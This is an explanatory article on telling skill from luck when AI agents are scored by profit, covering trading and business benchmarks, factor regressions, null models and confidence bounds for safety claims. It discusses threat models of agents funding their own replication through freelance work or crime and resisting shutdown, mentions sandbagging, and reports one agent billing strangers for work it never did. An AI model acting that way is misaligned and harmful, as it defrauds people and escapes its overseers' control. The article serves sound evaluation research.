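# Telling skill from luck when AI agents are tested on earning money

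## Why people test AI agents on earning money, and what a profit is made of

A profit test scores an AI agent by the money it earns. The agent is usually a large language model with tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a trading interface, and it acts over many steps with little or no human help. In 2025 and 2026, companies and researchers ran profit tests on financial markets, football odds, simulated shops, real businesses and freelance jobs. Some wanted to rank models by ability, and others wanted early warning of systems that could gather money and influence by themselves. Profit is hard to interpret for either purpose because it depends on market movements, the risks the agent took and chance, as well as skill.

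### Suleyman's test

In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (July 2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a successor to the Turing test based on profit. Alan Turing had suggested in 1950 that a machine counts as intelligent if a judge, conversing with it by text, cannot tell it from a person. Suleyman argued that language models had nearly passed that test, but that passing it did not show what they could achieve in the world. His "Modern Turing Test" would give an AI $100,000 and tell it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. People would still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the papers. Suleyman thought such a system might be as little as two years away.

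Earning money serves as a proxy for the broader ability to pursue a long chain of practical goals with little supervision. For the same reason, Suleyman also offered the test as a warning. He reasoned that a system that could build a business from a one-line instruction could also help win elections or break into a rival's computers, and he wanted a public conversation, and probably a pause, before anyone put one to work. Backlund and Petersson (2025) make a similar connection in *Vending-Bench*, where agents run a simulated vending machine. The task involves acquiring capital and managing resources, which they describe as capabilities with "dual-use potential", meaning that they could help run a shop but could also help a dangerous AI system fund itself.

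A writer at the technology site Hackaday objected that by Suleyman's measure "most of us aren't intelligent, either". Suleyman had said that he was not testing for intelligence as such, but the objection does point to a weakness in the threshold. Few competent people could multiply their money by ten in a few months, so an agent's failure to do it shows little about the agent's limits, and a single success could come from unusual ability or unusual luck. In January 2026 Suleyman, by then head of AI at Microsoft, restated the test in looser terms. Agarwal (2026), in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, quotes him as saying that the agent must turn $100,000 into $1 million "legally". This version drops the retail platform and the deadline, so a lucky gambler could pass it.

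### The case for profit as a score

Since 2024, supporters of profit tests have made a more technical case, mostly about prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. If a contract pays $1, a price of 30 cents serves as the crowd's estimate that the event has a 30% chance.

They argue that profit on such an exchange has a natural zero, because a trader who is no better than the average of the others breaks even before fees. A score of 60% on an exam, by contrast, means little without other candidates' scores for comparison. Profit also has no upper limit, whereas most AI benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare models, stop being informative once the best models score close to 100%. Laypeople and politicians can understand profit without explanation. The contracts cover elections, sport, weather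 and economic data, so a narrow specialist should not do well on all of them. The answers do not yet exist when the agent bets, so no model can have memorised them.

The boldest argument for scoring agents on profit is that nobody can game the score, because a trick that reliably makes money in a real market is itself worth having. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeats this argument, describing market outcomes as ground truth that "cannot be gamed or overfitted". However, agents have since found ways to seek money that no evaluator would want to count.

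Zero profit is a less reliable baseline than it looks. Bookmakers build a margin into their odds. In the football betting test *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), the margin is about 5.3%, so a bettor without skill should expect to lose roughly £5 of every £100 staked. Breaking even therefore takes some ability, unless the bets are very small. The rules require one bet per matchday but allow a penny stake, so an agent that bets pennies all season finishes near zero without showing whether it has any skill.

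The score also depends heavily on the venue. Zhang and colleagues ran the same six models on two exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket. The models lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket. The Polymarket trading started four weeks later, and its agents could search the whole exchange for contracts, while the Kalshi agents were limited to a fixed list of 29 series. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

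Because profit has no upper limit, one extreme result can dominate an average, and the evaluator then needs more results to learn what is typical.

### Four kinds of profit test

A run is one complete attempt by one agent, and the window is the range of dates over which the agent is tested.

In live trading or betting, agents place orders on a real market as events unfold. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), the American research lab Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, where several leading models each trade real money without human help and anyone can check their gains and losses. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested 21 models in live trading over 50 trading days, from August to October 2025. In Prediction Arena, each of the six models started with $10,000 of real money and lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of it over 57 days on Kalshi.

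A backtest replays past data as if it were happening now. KellyBench does this with the 2023–24 English Premier League season, one matchday at a time. The agent sees the fixtures and the bookmakers' odds, builds a statistical model, places its bets, and only then receives the results and the new player statistics. Grady and colleagues ran each AI model five times. Every one lost money on average, and the best lost 8%.

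Business tests put an agent in charge of a firm, usually a simulated one. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Its score is its bank balance on the last day, and the leading model averages about $15,500 over five runs. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), the agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and runs a software company for 500 simulated days. *AutoVend* (2026) lists simulations of supermarkets and online stores, most also from 2026.

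A few evaluators use real businesses. The closest so far to Suleyman's proposal is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, in which three leading models each ran five businesses they had invented. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, each business had $1,000, 77 hours and no human help. All fifteen lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, which made eleven of the twelve sales but lost $203 on average. Ranking by profit therefore put the model that did least at the top. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a rougher experiment, in which seven agents, each given $300 and a computer, earned no revenue in 72 hours. One of them billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations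 for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, defend such trials as early warnings but concede that each has a sample size of one.

Paid-work tests value an agent's output at what a client paid a person for the same job. The standard example is SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI researchers built from more than 1,400 freelance software tasks worth over $1 million in total. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed tasks worth about $403,000, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). *Remote Labor Index* (2025) extends the approach to other kinds of remote work, and *UpBench* (2025) describes its material as real, paid projects, largely from freelance platforms. The agent isn't paid, so its "earnings" are the total price of the tasks it passed. A few large jobs can swing that total, since single tasks in SWE-Lancer pay up to $32,000.

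### What a 12% return is made of

The tools for separating a profit into its parts come from finance, and an invented trading agent can illustrate them. The agent starts the year with $100,000 and ends it with $112,000. Its *return*, the gain divided by the starting sum, is 12%. Over the same year, an index fund, which simply holds the shares of the whole market, returns 10%. The index fund is the *reference portfolio*, which represents what the same money would have earned without skill. The agent's return is two percentage points higher, but that difference is not necessarily due to skill.

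The agent could have earned 4% of the 12% without risk, because Treasury bills, which are short loans to the government, paid 4% that year. *Excess return* is the return minus this safe rate, so the agent's excess return is 8% and the market's is 6%.

*Volatility* measures how widely returns swing. It is the standard deviation of returns, usually stated per year. Multiplying a monthly figure by the square root of 12 gives the yearly one, assuming that the months are independent. The *Sharpe ratio* is average excess return divided by volatility. In this example, the agent's excess return is 8% and the market's is 6%, and we treat this one year as the average. If the agent's volatility is 20% and the market's is 16%, the agent's ratio is 8/20 = 0.40 and the market's is 6/16 = 0.375, so most of the agent's lead disappears after adjusting for risk.

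*Beta* is the percentage a portfolio moves when the market moves by 1%. Here it is 1.2, perhaps because the agent borrowed money to buy more shares. Anyone with $100,000 could have borrowed another $20,000 at 4%, put the full $120,000 in the index fund and made 11.2% without any insight into shares.

Portfolios have other exposures too. Small companies as a group sometimes do better than large ones, and a portfolio weighted towards them gains from this whether or not its owner chose the right small companies. If small companies beat large ones by 2 points that year, and the agent's exposure to the gap was 0.2, that exposure added another 0.4 points to its return.

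| Part of the return | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Safe rate | Treasury bills | 4.0 |
| Market exposure | 1.2 × (10 − 4) | 7.2 |
| Other exposures | 0.2 × 2 | 0.4 |
| Alpha and noise together | what remains | 0.4 |
| Total return | | 12.0 |

As an equation, with R for the agent's return, F for the safe rate, M for the market's return and S for the gap between small and large companies:

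R − F = α + β(M − F) + s·S + ε

Here β is beta and s is the exposure to small companies. Analysts estimate both by fitting the equation to many days or months of returns. *Alpha*, written α, is the average return left after subtracting what the exposures earned. Noise, written ε, is how far the leftover return in this period was above or below that average. A single year's result gives only the sum of alpha and noise, so the agent's 0.4 points might be an alpha of 0.4 with no noise, or an alpha of −0.6 plus one point of good luck.

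The answer depends far more on the agent's exposures than on its total profit. If the same agent had earned its 12% with a beta of 0.5 and no lean towards small companies, the market would account for only 3 points, and 5 would remain. Two agents with the same profit can therefore provide very different evidence of skill.

*Skill* here means the part of expected profit that would recur in new periods or runs and that the reference portfolio and the risk taken do not explain. In a trading test, alpha is the usual estimate of skill. *Luck* is the difference between the observed profit and the profit expected from the agent's skill and exposures, so it includes more than ε. If investors had expected the market to beat Treasury bills by 5 points and it beat them by 6, then 1.2 points of this agent's market return were also luck, of a kind that everyone who held shares that year had.

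Whether 0.4 points could be noise depends on how large the noise usually is. The *standard error* of an estimate measures how much it would typically differ from the true value if the measurement were repeated. For an average of n independent observations, it is their standard deviation divided by √n. If the agent's leftover return varies by 1.44 points from month to month, the standard error of its monthly average over twelve months is 1.44/√12, or about 0.42 points, which is 5 points a year. The *t-statistic* is the estimate divided by its standard error, here 0.4/5 = 0.08. The usual threshold is about 2, because an agent with no alpha gets a t-statistic further than that from zero, in either direction, only about one time in twenty. This agent would have needed ten points of leftover return to reach the threshold in a year. Even in the version with a beta of 0.5 and 5 points left over,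 the t-statistic is only 1.

The same split applies outside financial markets, though the components differ. A football bettor has almost no exposure to the stock market, but pays the bookmaker's margin and faces a lot of noise. A shop's takings depend on the season and the kind of goods it happens to sell. In the Make Me a Million-Bench, Claude's five businesses lost between $95 and $503, a range more than twice the gap between the best and worst models' averages.

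### A thousand coin-flippers

The bar of 2 suits a test of one agent that the evaluator chose in advance. It fails when many agents compete and people focus on the winner. If 1,000 traders decide everything by flipping a coin, each has an even chance of beating the market in any year. After ten years, about 55 will have beaten it at least eight times, and about 11 at least nine times. A given trader has a 1 in 1,024 chance of beating it all ten years, but there is a 62% chance that at least one of the 1,000 will. That trader would have no skill, and would still have only an even chance of beating the market in the eleventh year.

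Luck also produces impressive results when gains vary in size. If each of the 1,000 traders has zero alpha and the same 5-point standard error as the agent above, with normally distributed noise, about 23 of them will have a t-statistic above 2 after one year. The highest t-statistic will typically be about 3.2, which corresponds to an apparent alpha of 16 points. The coin-flippers are a simple *null model*, a group of agents without skill that face the same rules and costs as the real entrants. Their results show what luck alone produces, so a top result is impressive only by the amount it exceeds the best of theirs.

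AI tests have far fewer entrants, but the effect already appears in them. Three of the 25 runs in KellyBench ended in profit, and each came from a model that lost money on average over its five runs. An evaluator who ran each model only once could easily have gotten one of the profitable runs and reported that the model makes money by betting.

### Why mutual funds are the model

Economists faced this problem decades earlier with mutual funds, which pool the savings of many investors and pay a manager to choose what to buy. Thousands of funds have competed, many of them for decades, and they must publish their returns. Since the 1960s economists have argued over whether the managers with the best records are skilled or just the luckiest of a large group. In doing so, they have had to work out how to choose a fair comparison, how to count the funds that closed, and how many good records to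 expect by chance. Evaluators of AI agents mostly have days or weeks of data rather than decades, but they can run the same agent through the same year again in a backtest or simulation, which fund researchers can't do with a manager.

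## Stating the claim first: ranking models, proving skill or ruling out danger

The same profit can support one claim but not another. The invented trading agent with the 12% return made $12,000 that year, more than a rival that made $9,000, but this gave almost no evidence of skill. If the agent costs $1 an hour to run, or $8,760 a year, its profit covers its running costs with over $3,000 left. An agent that only held the index fund would also have covered those costs.

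The evaluator therefore has to choose the claim before the first run. The claim determines which quantity to estimate, which mistake to guard against, and which *null hypothesis* to use. The null hypothesis is the assumption that the results must contradict before anyone accepts the claim.

| Claim | Quantity to estimate | Null hypothesis | Costlier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A earns more than model B | Difference in expected profit under the same conditions | No difference | Usually neither |
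| This agent has skill | Alpha, or its equivalent outside trading | No skill | Crediting a lucky agent |
| This agent cannot support itself | Expected revenue minus operating cost | Revenue covers cost | Clearing a capable agent |

One model can rank above another even if both lose money, and any luck they share, such as a rising market, largely cancels out. The evaluator still has to say whether "earns more" means a higher average profit or a better chance of making one, because the two can favor different models. In *Vending-Bench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs and o3-mini with $907, but o3-mini increased its net worth in four runs and Claude in only three. If the two models cost about the same, wrongly choosing either one loses a buyer about the same amount.

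When the claim is that an agent has skill, the two possible errors differ more in the harm they do. An investor who believes a false claim may hand over savings to an agent that was only lucky, while one who overlooks a skilled agent can still buy an index fund. It therefore makes sense to assume an agent has no skill until there is evidence that it does.

In a safety test, the evaluator should start from the opposite assumption, that the agent can support itself, and look for evidence strong enough to reject it. Precautions against a harmless agent take time and money, but clearing a capable one could do far more damage.

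### Why money appears in threat models

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a system could cause harm. One such model involves "autonomous replication and adaptation", a set of abilities that Kinniment, Sato and colleagues described in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). An agent with these abilities can make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and use money or other resources to get more computing power. It can also install itself on new machines and change its approach when a strategy fails.

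Money matters in this account because every copy of the agent needs a computer to run on. Once copies multiply outside human control, an evaluator has to consider what thousands or millions of them might do over several years. They could spend their earnings on running faster or training stronger successors. Even crude methods, such as blackmail or paying people to commit crimes, could do serious harm at that scale. The definition doesn't require the agent to escape from its developer, because Kinniment and colleagues wanted it to cover cases where someone has already stolen or leaked the model.

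"Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks" tested four agents, built on GPT-4 and Claude, on twelve tasks that included setting up a Bitcoin wallet and stealing a volunteer's password with a fake email. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. None of the tasks required making a profit.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds the evolutionary argument that if copies of an agent differ in how well they earn, the better earners will multiply and replace the rest. Early results could therefore understate what the population can do later.

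### The break-even condition

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, state the financial part of this threat model as an inequality. An agent can fund itself over a chosen period, such as a week, if

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is expected revenue. The costs on the right are running the model, paying for outside tools, renting servers and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts.

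Many profit tests leave out most of the agent's costs. The 2025 version of Vending-Bench charged the agent $2 a day for the machine, but its score didn't subtract the price of the roughly 25 million tokens (word fragments that the model reads or writes) in a typical run. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that reportedly published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a system that costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations. At that rate, a week of continuous work would cost $168, leaving $32 of the $200 for all other costs. Running costs can therefore use up most of a small income, though one good week doesn't establish expected revenue.

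Breaking even is also a different standard from skill, because an unskilled agent with enough capital can cover its costs with interest from Treasury bills. An agent that costs $8,760 a year needs $73,000 to break even at a 12% return, so a safety claim has to specify the starting sum.

An agent that breaks even can still be easy to stop. If it runs on a single rented server, it disappears when the host closes the account. Qu and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that new copies must start up faster than people take old ones down. On the other hand, an agent that steals its computing power may have almost no bill to pay, so we can learn little about that case from a test of honest profit.

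### Why "no significant profit" is weak evidence of safety

Suppose an agent averages a profit of $50 per run after operating costs over five runs, with a standard deviation of $150 between runs. The standard error is 150/√5, or about $67, so the t-statistic is 0.75. An evaluator testing for skill could fairly report no significant profit. That report would be badly misleading as a safety finding, because the best estimate is that the agent earns more than it costs to run.

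A safety test needs an *upper confidence bound*, a figure calculated to fall below the agent's true average profit in no more than 5% of repeated tests. With five runs and roughly normal profits, the 95% bound is the observed average plus 2.13 standard errors, which here is $193. If the agent had lost $20 on average, the bound would still be $123. Ruling out self-support requires a bound below zero, so neither result rules it out.

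METR, the evaluation organisation that grew out of the team behind the twelve-task study, included this rule in a 2024 example protocol for autonomy risks. It applies when a developer's safety case depends on 95% confidence that a model is below some threshold. If the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold, the evaluator must either keep rerunning all the tasks until the interval excludes it, or treat the model as above the threshold. METR's protocol scores agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, but the rule works equally well for money.

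### Upper bounds when every run fails

Averages can hide rare large wins, so it also helps to count successes. The evaluator defines a success in advance, for instance a run whose revenue covers its costs. If the true chance of success is p and the runs are independent, the chance that all n runs fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p_upper = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

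| Runs, all failures | Upper 95% bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 119 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Five failures out of five, a common number of runs in published tests, are therefore compatible with an agent that succeeds almost half the time. A two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end, would put the upper limit at 52%. Bringing the one-sided bound down to 5% takes about 60 straight failures, or 93 runs if one of them succeeds. When every run fails, 3/n is close to the one-sided bound once the number of runs, n, is above about 20.

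Whether 5% is low enough depends on what an attempt costs and what a success pays. If each attempt costs C, a success brings in V and a failure brings in nothing, then an agent with success rate p has expected revenue of pV per attempt and breaks even at p = C/V. An agent that spends $5 on each attempt at a $200 freelance job breaks even if it completes one job in 40, or 2.5%. Sixty failures without a success wouldn't rule out that rate, and 119 barely would. Clients might ban an agent that botched 39 jobs out of 40, but that claim about freelance platforms needs its own evidence.

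METR's protocol also requires a correction for early stopping, because each extra look at the data gives the evaluator another chance to reach a wrong conclusion. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 10%, and an evaluator hopes to show that it is lower. The evaluator could clear the agent if it has no successes in 29 runs, or if it has at most one in 46. Either rule alone would wrongly clear the agent just under 5% of the time. An evaluator who checks after 29 runs, and continues to 46 if there has been a success, would wrongly clear it 7.2% of the time.

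All of this, including the table, assumes independent runs. Five agents trading through the same week share their luck, so they provide less evidence than five independent runs would.

### Failures that a better setup would fix

An upper bound applies only to the agent as tested. If the evaluator wrote a poor prompt or supplied a broken web browser, 60 failures put a tight limit on how often that setup succeeds, but the same model might do better with a good prompt and a working browser. Kinniment and colleagues wrote that their own results "do not upper-bound the risk" from a model, because other people could train it further or give it better tools.

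*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can. METR's elicitation guidelines separate "spurious" failures from "real" ones. A spurious failure has an easy, general fix, as with a crash, a refusal on ethical grounds, or giving up with most of the budget unspent. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. Evaluators should try to reduce real failures on practice tasks, but may count any that remain in the final test as failures. When a failure is spurious, they should fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success.

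How these runs are treated can change the result. Suppose all five runs fail, two of them because the agent refused to contact customers. Dropping those two leaves no successes in three runs and an upper bound of 63%. Counting them as successes gives two in five and a bound of 81%. The football agent that bets only pennies presents a similar problem, because it might behave differently under a different instruction.

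Refusals are a particular concern because someone who stole the model could train it to stop refusing. In one run of the fake-email task, the agent refused ten times, in about 6% of its actions. Staff replaced each refusal with a statement that it was willing to go on, then let it continue, because they wanted to measure its ability rather than its willingness to use it.

A model might also *sandbag*, performing worse in a test than it would in real use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) suggests either finding an elicitation method that overcomes this or using a conservative upper bound on the model's results. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also calls for conservative evaluations, because outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a capability than the company put into testing for it. Neither framework gives a formula for how much margin to add, so the evaluator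 has to justify the amount separately from the statistical bound.

### Many copies at once

Someone who runs an agent, or an agent that runs itself, can run many copies. Suppose each copy costs $100 a month and has a 5% chance of earning $2,500, and otherwise earns nothing. Nineteen copies in twenty lose money, but the average revenue per copy is $125. If each winner spends its earnings on 25 copies for the next month, a group of 1,000 grows on average by a quarter each month and reaches about 14,500 after a year. A line consisting of one copy and its successors has about a 2% chance of never dying out. With 100 independent copies at the start, the chance that at least one line survives is 86%.

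If the prize is reduced to $1,500, average revenue falls to $75, which is below cost, and the group shrinks by a quarter each month. Out of 1,000 copies, about 32 remain after a year. A few lucky copies can fund the others for a while, but in the long run growth depends on average earnings. An evaluator who reports only that the typical run lost money has not shown whether the group will grow or shrink.

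The same calculation can include shutdowns. If hosts remove 30% of the copies each month, the growth factor in the first example falls from 1.25 to 0.875, and the group shrinks even though the average copy earns more than it costs. Copies of one model may also all place the same bet and go broke together, which makes the group's growth harder to predict.

### Trading, paid work and crime are different abilities

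Critics can reasonably object that profit is a poor sign of danger because agents can earn it in so many ways. A program that trades shares well may be unable to rent a server, and an agent that loses money betting on football may write persuasive fraudulent emails. Profit in one market doesn't show that an agent has the other abilities Kinniment and colleagues list, and a loss there is weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere.

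The objection is most damaging to attempts to clear an agent. An agent needs only one reliable source of income, so the evaluator has to show that the upper bound for every plausible source falls below break-even. Testing more sources doesn't raise the risk of wrongly clearing the agent by chance. If freelance work would support the agent, the evaluator can clear it only if the freelance test errs, which happens at most 5% of the time however many other tests there are. The tests can't rule out income from sources they don't cover.

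Earning money through crime is the hardest to test, because evaluators cannot let an agent steal from real people. In their password task, Kinniment and colleagues intercepted the agent's emails and simulated the target's replies. The GPT-4 agent failed partly because it researched a different person with the target's name. This kind of simulation can show that an agent lacks a skill, but not how much a real fraud would earn.

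Profit is more useful as a warning. Anthropic let a model run a small shop in its office and called such a business "a good preliminary test" of whether AI can manage and acquire economic resources. If an agent repeatedly covered its full costs in an ordinary business, that would be a good reason to test whether it could also copy itself and resist shutdown.

### How laboratories and evaluators treat earning money

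Leading laboratories' safety frameworks currently give little weight to earning money. OpenAI's 2025 framework includes acquiring resources in its definition of autonomous replication, but it lists replication as a "Research Category", a group of risks that need more study before OpenAI sets thresholds and required safeguards for them. In August 2026, Axios reported that the company was revising the framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

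Google's framework sets capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, and stealth combined with a model's awareness of its own situation. It sets none for income or replication. Its first version, from May 2024, had an "Autonomy" domain, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

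Evaluators more often test other parts of the threat model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) examines whether agents copy themselves to other machines, including when an automated process keeps shutting down their services. Its definition of self-replication does not include earning money. METR has judged the risk of "rogue replication" partly by *time horizon*. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes tasks that take a person an hour about half the time. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model from 2025, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts the horizon needed for replication at weeks, so even the upper end of the interval was well short, though this result does not rule out the risk from later models.

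A time horizon doesn't show whether an agent's income would cover its costs. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues complained that comprehensive benchmarks measuring revenue and operating cost together were still lacking.

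## Choosing what to compare the profit with

How strongly a profit suggests skill depends on what the evaluator compares it with. The hypothetical trading agent that made 12% beat the comparison by between 0.4 and 12 percentage points, depending on which comparison the evaluator chose.

| Comparison | Return (%) | Agent's lead (points) | How an agent could still win without skill or luck |
|---|---|---|---|
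| Zero | 0 | 12.0 | Leaving the money in Treasury bills |
| Safe rate | 4.0 | 8.0 | Holding shares while the market rises |
| Index fund over the same days | 10.0 | 2.0 | Borrowing to hold more shares |
| Index fund with the agent's beta | 11.2 | 0.8 | Leaning towards small companies |
| Factor regression | 11.6 | 0.4 | Exposures that the factors leave out |

The strictest comparison is with random choices made under the agent's own rules. Calculating it requires a record of the agent's trades, which the yearly totals above don't provide.

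### Picking the index

The index should contain what the agent was allowed to buy. In *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), 13 models each had $100,000 to trade 20 large US stocks over 82 trading days. The baseline was to put equal sums into all 20 stocks on the first day and hold them, which earned 0.4%. Eight of the 13 models earned more, by up to 2.1 percentage points, although the abstract describes most models as struggling to beat this baseline.

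Whether an agent appears to have done well can depend on the benchmark. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested agents on 56 companies that are among the largest in the US today. In 2020, a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 17.2%, while equal holdings of the 56 stocks returned 40.1%, because the list favors companies that went on to do well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned 25.4% that year, more than the fund but less than equal holdings of the 56 stocks. An evaluator who chooses the benchmark after seeing the results can therefore report that the agent beat it or that the agent fell short.

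The comparison must also cover the same dates as the agent's run. The S&P 500 fund lost a third of its value in 23 trading days in early 2020, so an agent that started a month later would have faced a very different market.

### Matching the risk

To match an agent's risk, the evaluator mixes the index fund with Treasury bills, or with borrowed money, until the mixture is as risky as the agent's portfolio. Matching on beta gives the 11.2% return in the table. Matching on volatility gives 11.5%, because the agent's volatility of 20% is 1.25 times the market's 16%, and 4 + 1.25 × 6 = 11.5. The two returns can differ much more for an agent that puts everything into one or two stocks, because most of a single stock's risk is unrelated to the market and so raises volatility without raising beta.

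Risk matters just as much when the market falls. In 2022, the S&P 500 fund lost 18.6%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 8.4% on average in Wang's test. But Gemini's beta was 0.46, and a portfolio with 46% in the fund and the rest in cash would have lost about 8.6%, before interest on the cash.

### Jensen's regression

In practice the evaluator has to estimate beta and alpha together from a series of returns. Jensen (1968), in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964*, did this for 115 funds with the regression

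Rₜ − Fₜ = α + β(Mₜ − Fₜ) + εₜ

This equation uses the same symbols as the earlier one for the 12% return but leaves out the term for small companies, and t is the period. Buying stocks at random and holding them has an expected alpha of zero, so alpha measures whether a fund is good or bad in itself.

Five months of invented returns are enough to show the calculation. All figures are percentages, and the safe rate has already been subtracted from the market's and the agent's returns.

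| Month | Market | Agent | Fitted line | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | −1.1 | −2.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | −1.7 | 0.3 | −2.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 |

The market returns 1.0% a month on average and the agent 1.5%. The market's monthly returns differ from its average by −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3 percentage points, and the squares of these differences add up to 20. The agent's returns differ from its own average by −2.6, −3.2, 0, 2.2 and 3.6 points. Multiplying each of these by the market's difference in the same month and adding the results gives 24. Beta is therefore 24/20 = 1.2, and alpha is 1.5 − 1.2 × 1.0 = 0.3% a month.

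The squared leftovers add up to 6. Dividing by 3, the five months minus the two quantities estimated, gives a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of 1.41. The standard error of alpha is 1.41 × √(1/5 + 1.0²/20) = 0.71, where 1.0 is the market's average and 20 is the sum of its squared deviations from that average. The t-statistic is 0.3/0.71 = 0.42. With only five months of data, the usual significance threshold of 2 rises to 3.2, so this alpha is far from significant.

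Jensen used 10 to 20 yearly returns for each of 115 funds. The average beta was 0.84, so comparing the funds directly with the index would have been unfair to them in a period when shares rose. Even after adjusting for beta, the average alpha was −1.1% a year after expenses and −0.4% before management expenses. Only three funds had a significantly positive alpha.

The regression works best when beta stays roughly constant. Jensen showed that if a manager correctly raises exposure before the market rises, the estimated beta is too low and alpha too high. Bad timing has the opposite effect. The agents in Wang's 2020 test held 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at its low and 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. An average beta describes such agents poorly, so the evaluator should also report how much they held in stocks over time.

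### Carhart's four factors

In 1997 Mark Carhart, who was studying whether good fund records last, used a regression with three more exposures:

Rₜ − Fₜ = α + β(Mₜ − Fₜ) + s·Sₜ + v·Vₜ + w·Wₜ + εₜ

- Sₜ is again the gap between small and large companies.
- Vₜ is the return of "value" stocks, which are cheap relative to the company's accounting value, minus that of expensive "growth" stocks.
- Wₜ is the return of stocks that rose most over the past year minus that of stocks that rose least, a difference known as momentum.
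- The coefficients v and w are exposures, like β and s.

An agent that simply buys last year's winners, for example, will have a positive w, and its alpha will not include what momentum earned.

Adding factors can change the result considerably. Gemini's loss in 2022 looked average for its beta, but Wang's four-factor regression, which also subtracts what Gemini's other exposures earned, gives it an alpha of −8.9% a year. Most of the agents leaned away from growth stocks, which helped them as the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 fell by about a third.

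The factors have to suit the market. For example, stock factors explain little about how much a cryptocurrency-trading agent earns. The return of bitcoin or a basket of large coins is a more natural starting point for such an agent.

### Comparing each stock with similar stocks

A regression needs many periods to estimate exposures, and an agent may change its style in the meantime. Kent Daniel, Mark Grinblatt, Sheridan Titman and Russ Wermers avoided this problem in 1997 by looking at what funds held. They sorted stocks into five groups by company size, split each group into five by accounting value relative to price, and split each of those into five by the past year's return. They then compared every stock a fund held with the average of its group, one of 125:

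Selection = Σ wⱼ(Rⱼ − Bⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the share of the portfolio in stock j at the start of the period, Rⱼ is that stock's return and Bⱼ is the return of its group. Suppose an agent has 60% of its money in a stock that gains 5% while its group gains 4%, and 40% in a stock that loses 1% while its group loses 3%. The agent's selection return is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 percentage points.

Researchers often see a fund's holdings only once a quarter, so they miss the trades in between. An evaluator can record every order an agent places, so holdings-based measures suit AI tests especially well. These measures leave out trading costs, which the evaluator must subtract separately.

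### Random choices under the agent's own rules

The average return of similar stocks shows what to expect without skill, but not how far a lucky agent might exceed it. A null model, which simulates random choices, shows both. Wang kept the day and direction of each buy or sell but replaced the stock with a random one from the same sector, such as energy or health care. Repeating this 1,000 times gave a distribution of results for picking stocks at random within the agent's chosen sectors. An agent whose real result is higher than 950 of the 1,000 is at the 95th percentile. Agents without skill should average about the 50th.

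The random version of the agent's trades should keep everything that is not under test, including cash, position sizes and trading costs. The comparison can't measure skill at anything the random version keeps. For example, if each stock is swapped for a random one from the same sector and the dates stay the same, the agent gets no credit for choosing the right sector or for selling before a crash. To test those abilities, the evaluator has to randomise the sectors or the dates as well.

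The method also works where no factors exist. For a football bettor, the null model can place random bets of the same size at similar odds, so that it also pays the bookmaker's margin.

### No alpha in 91 runs

Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, combines a factor regression with random swaps. Each agent started with $100,000 and could hold up to ten of the 56 stocks, but could not borrow or bet on falling prices. After every fifth trading day, it received prices, indicators and headlines, and the simulator filled its orders at the next morning's opening price. Each order cost 0.05%, plus allowances for overnight price moves and for the order's effect on the price.

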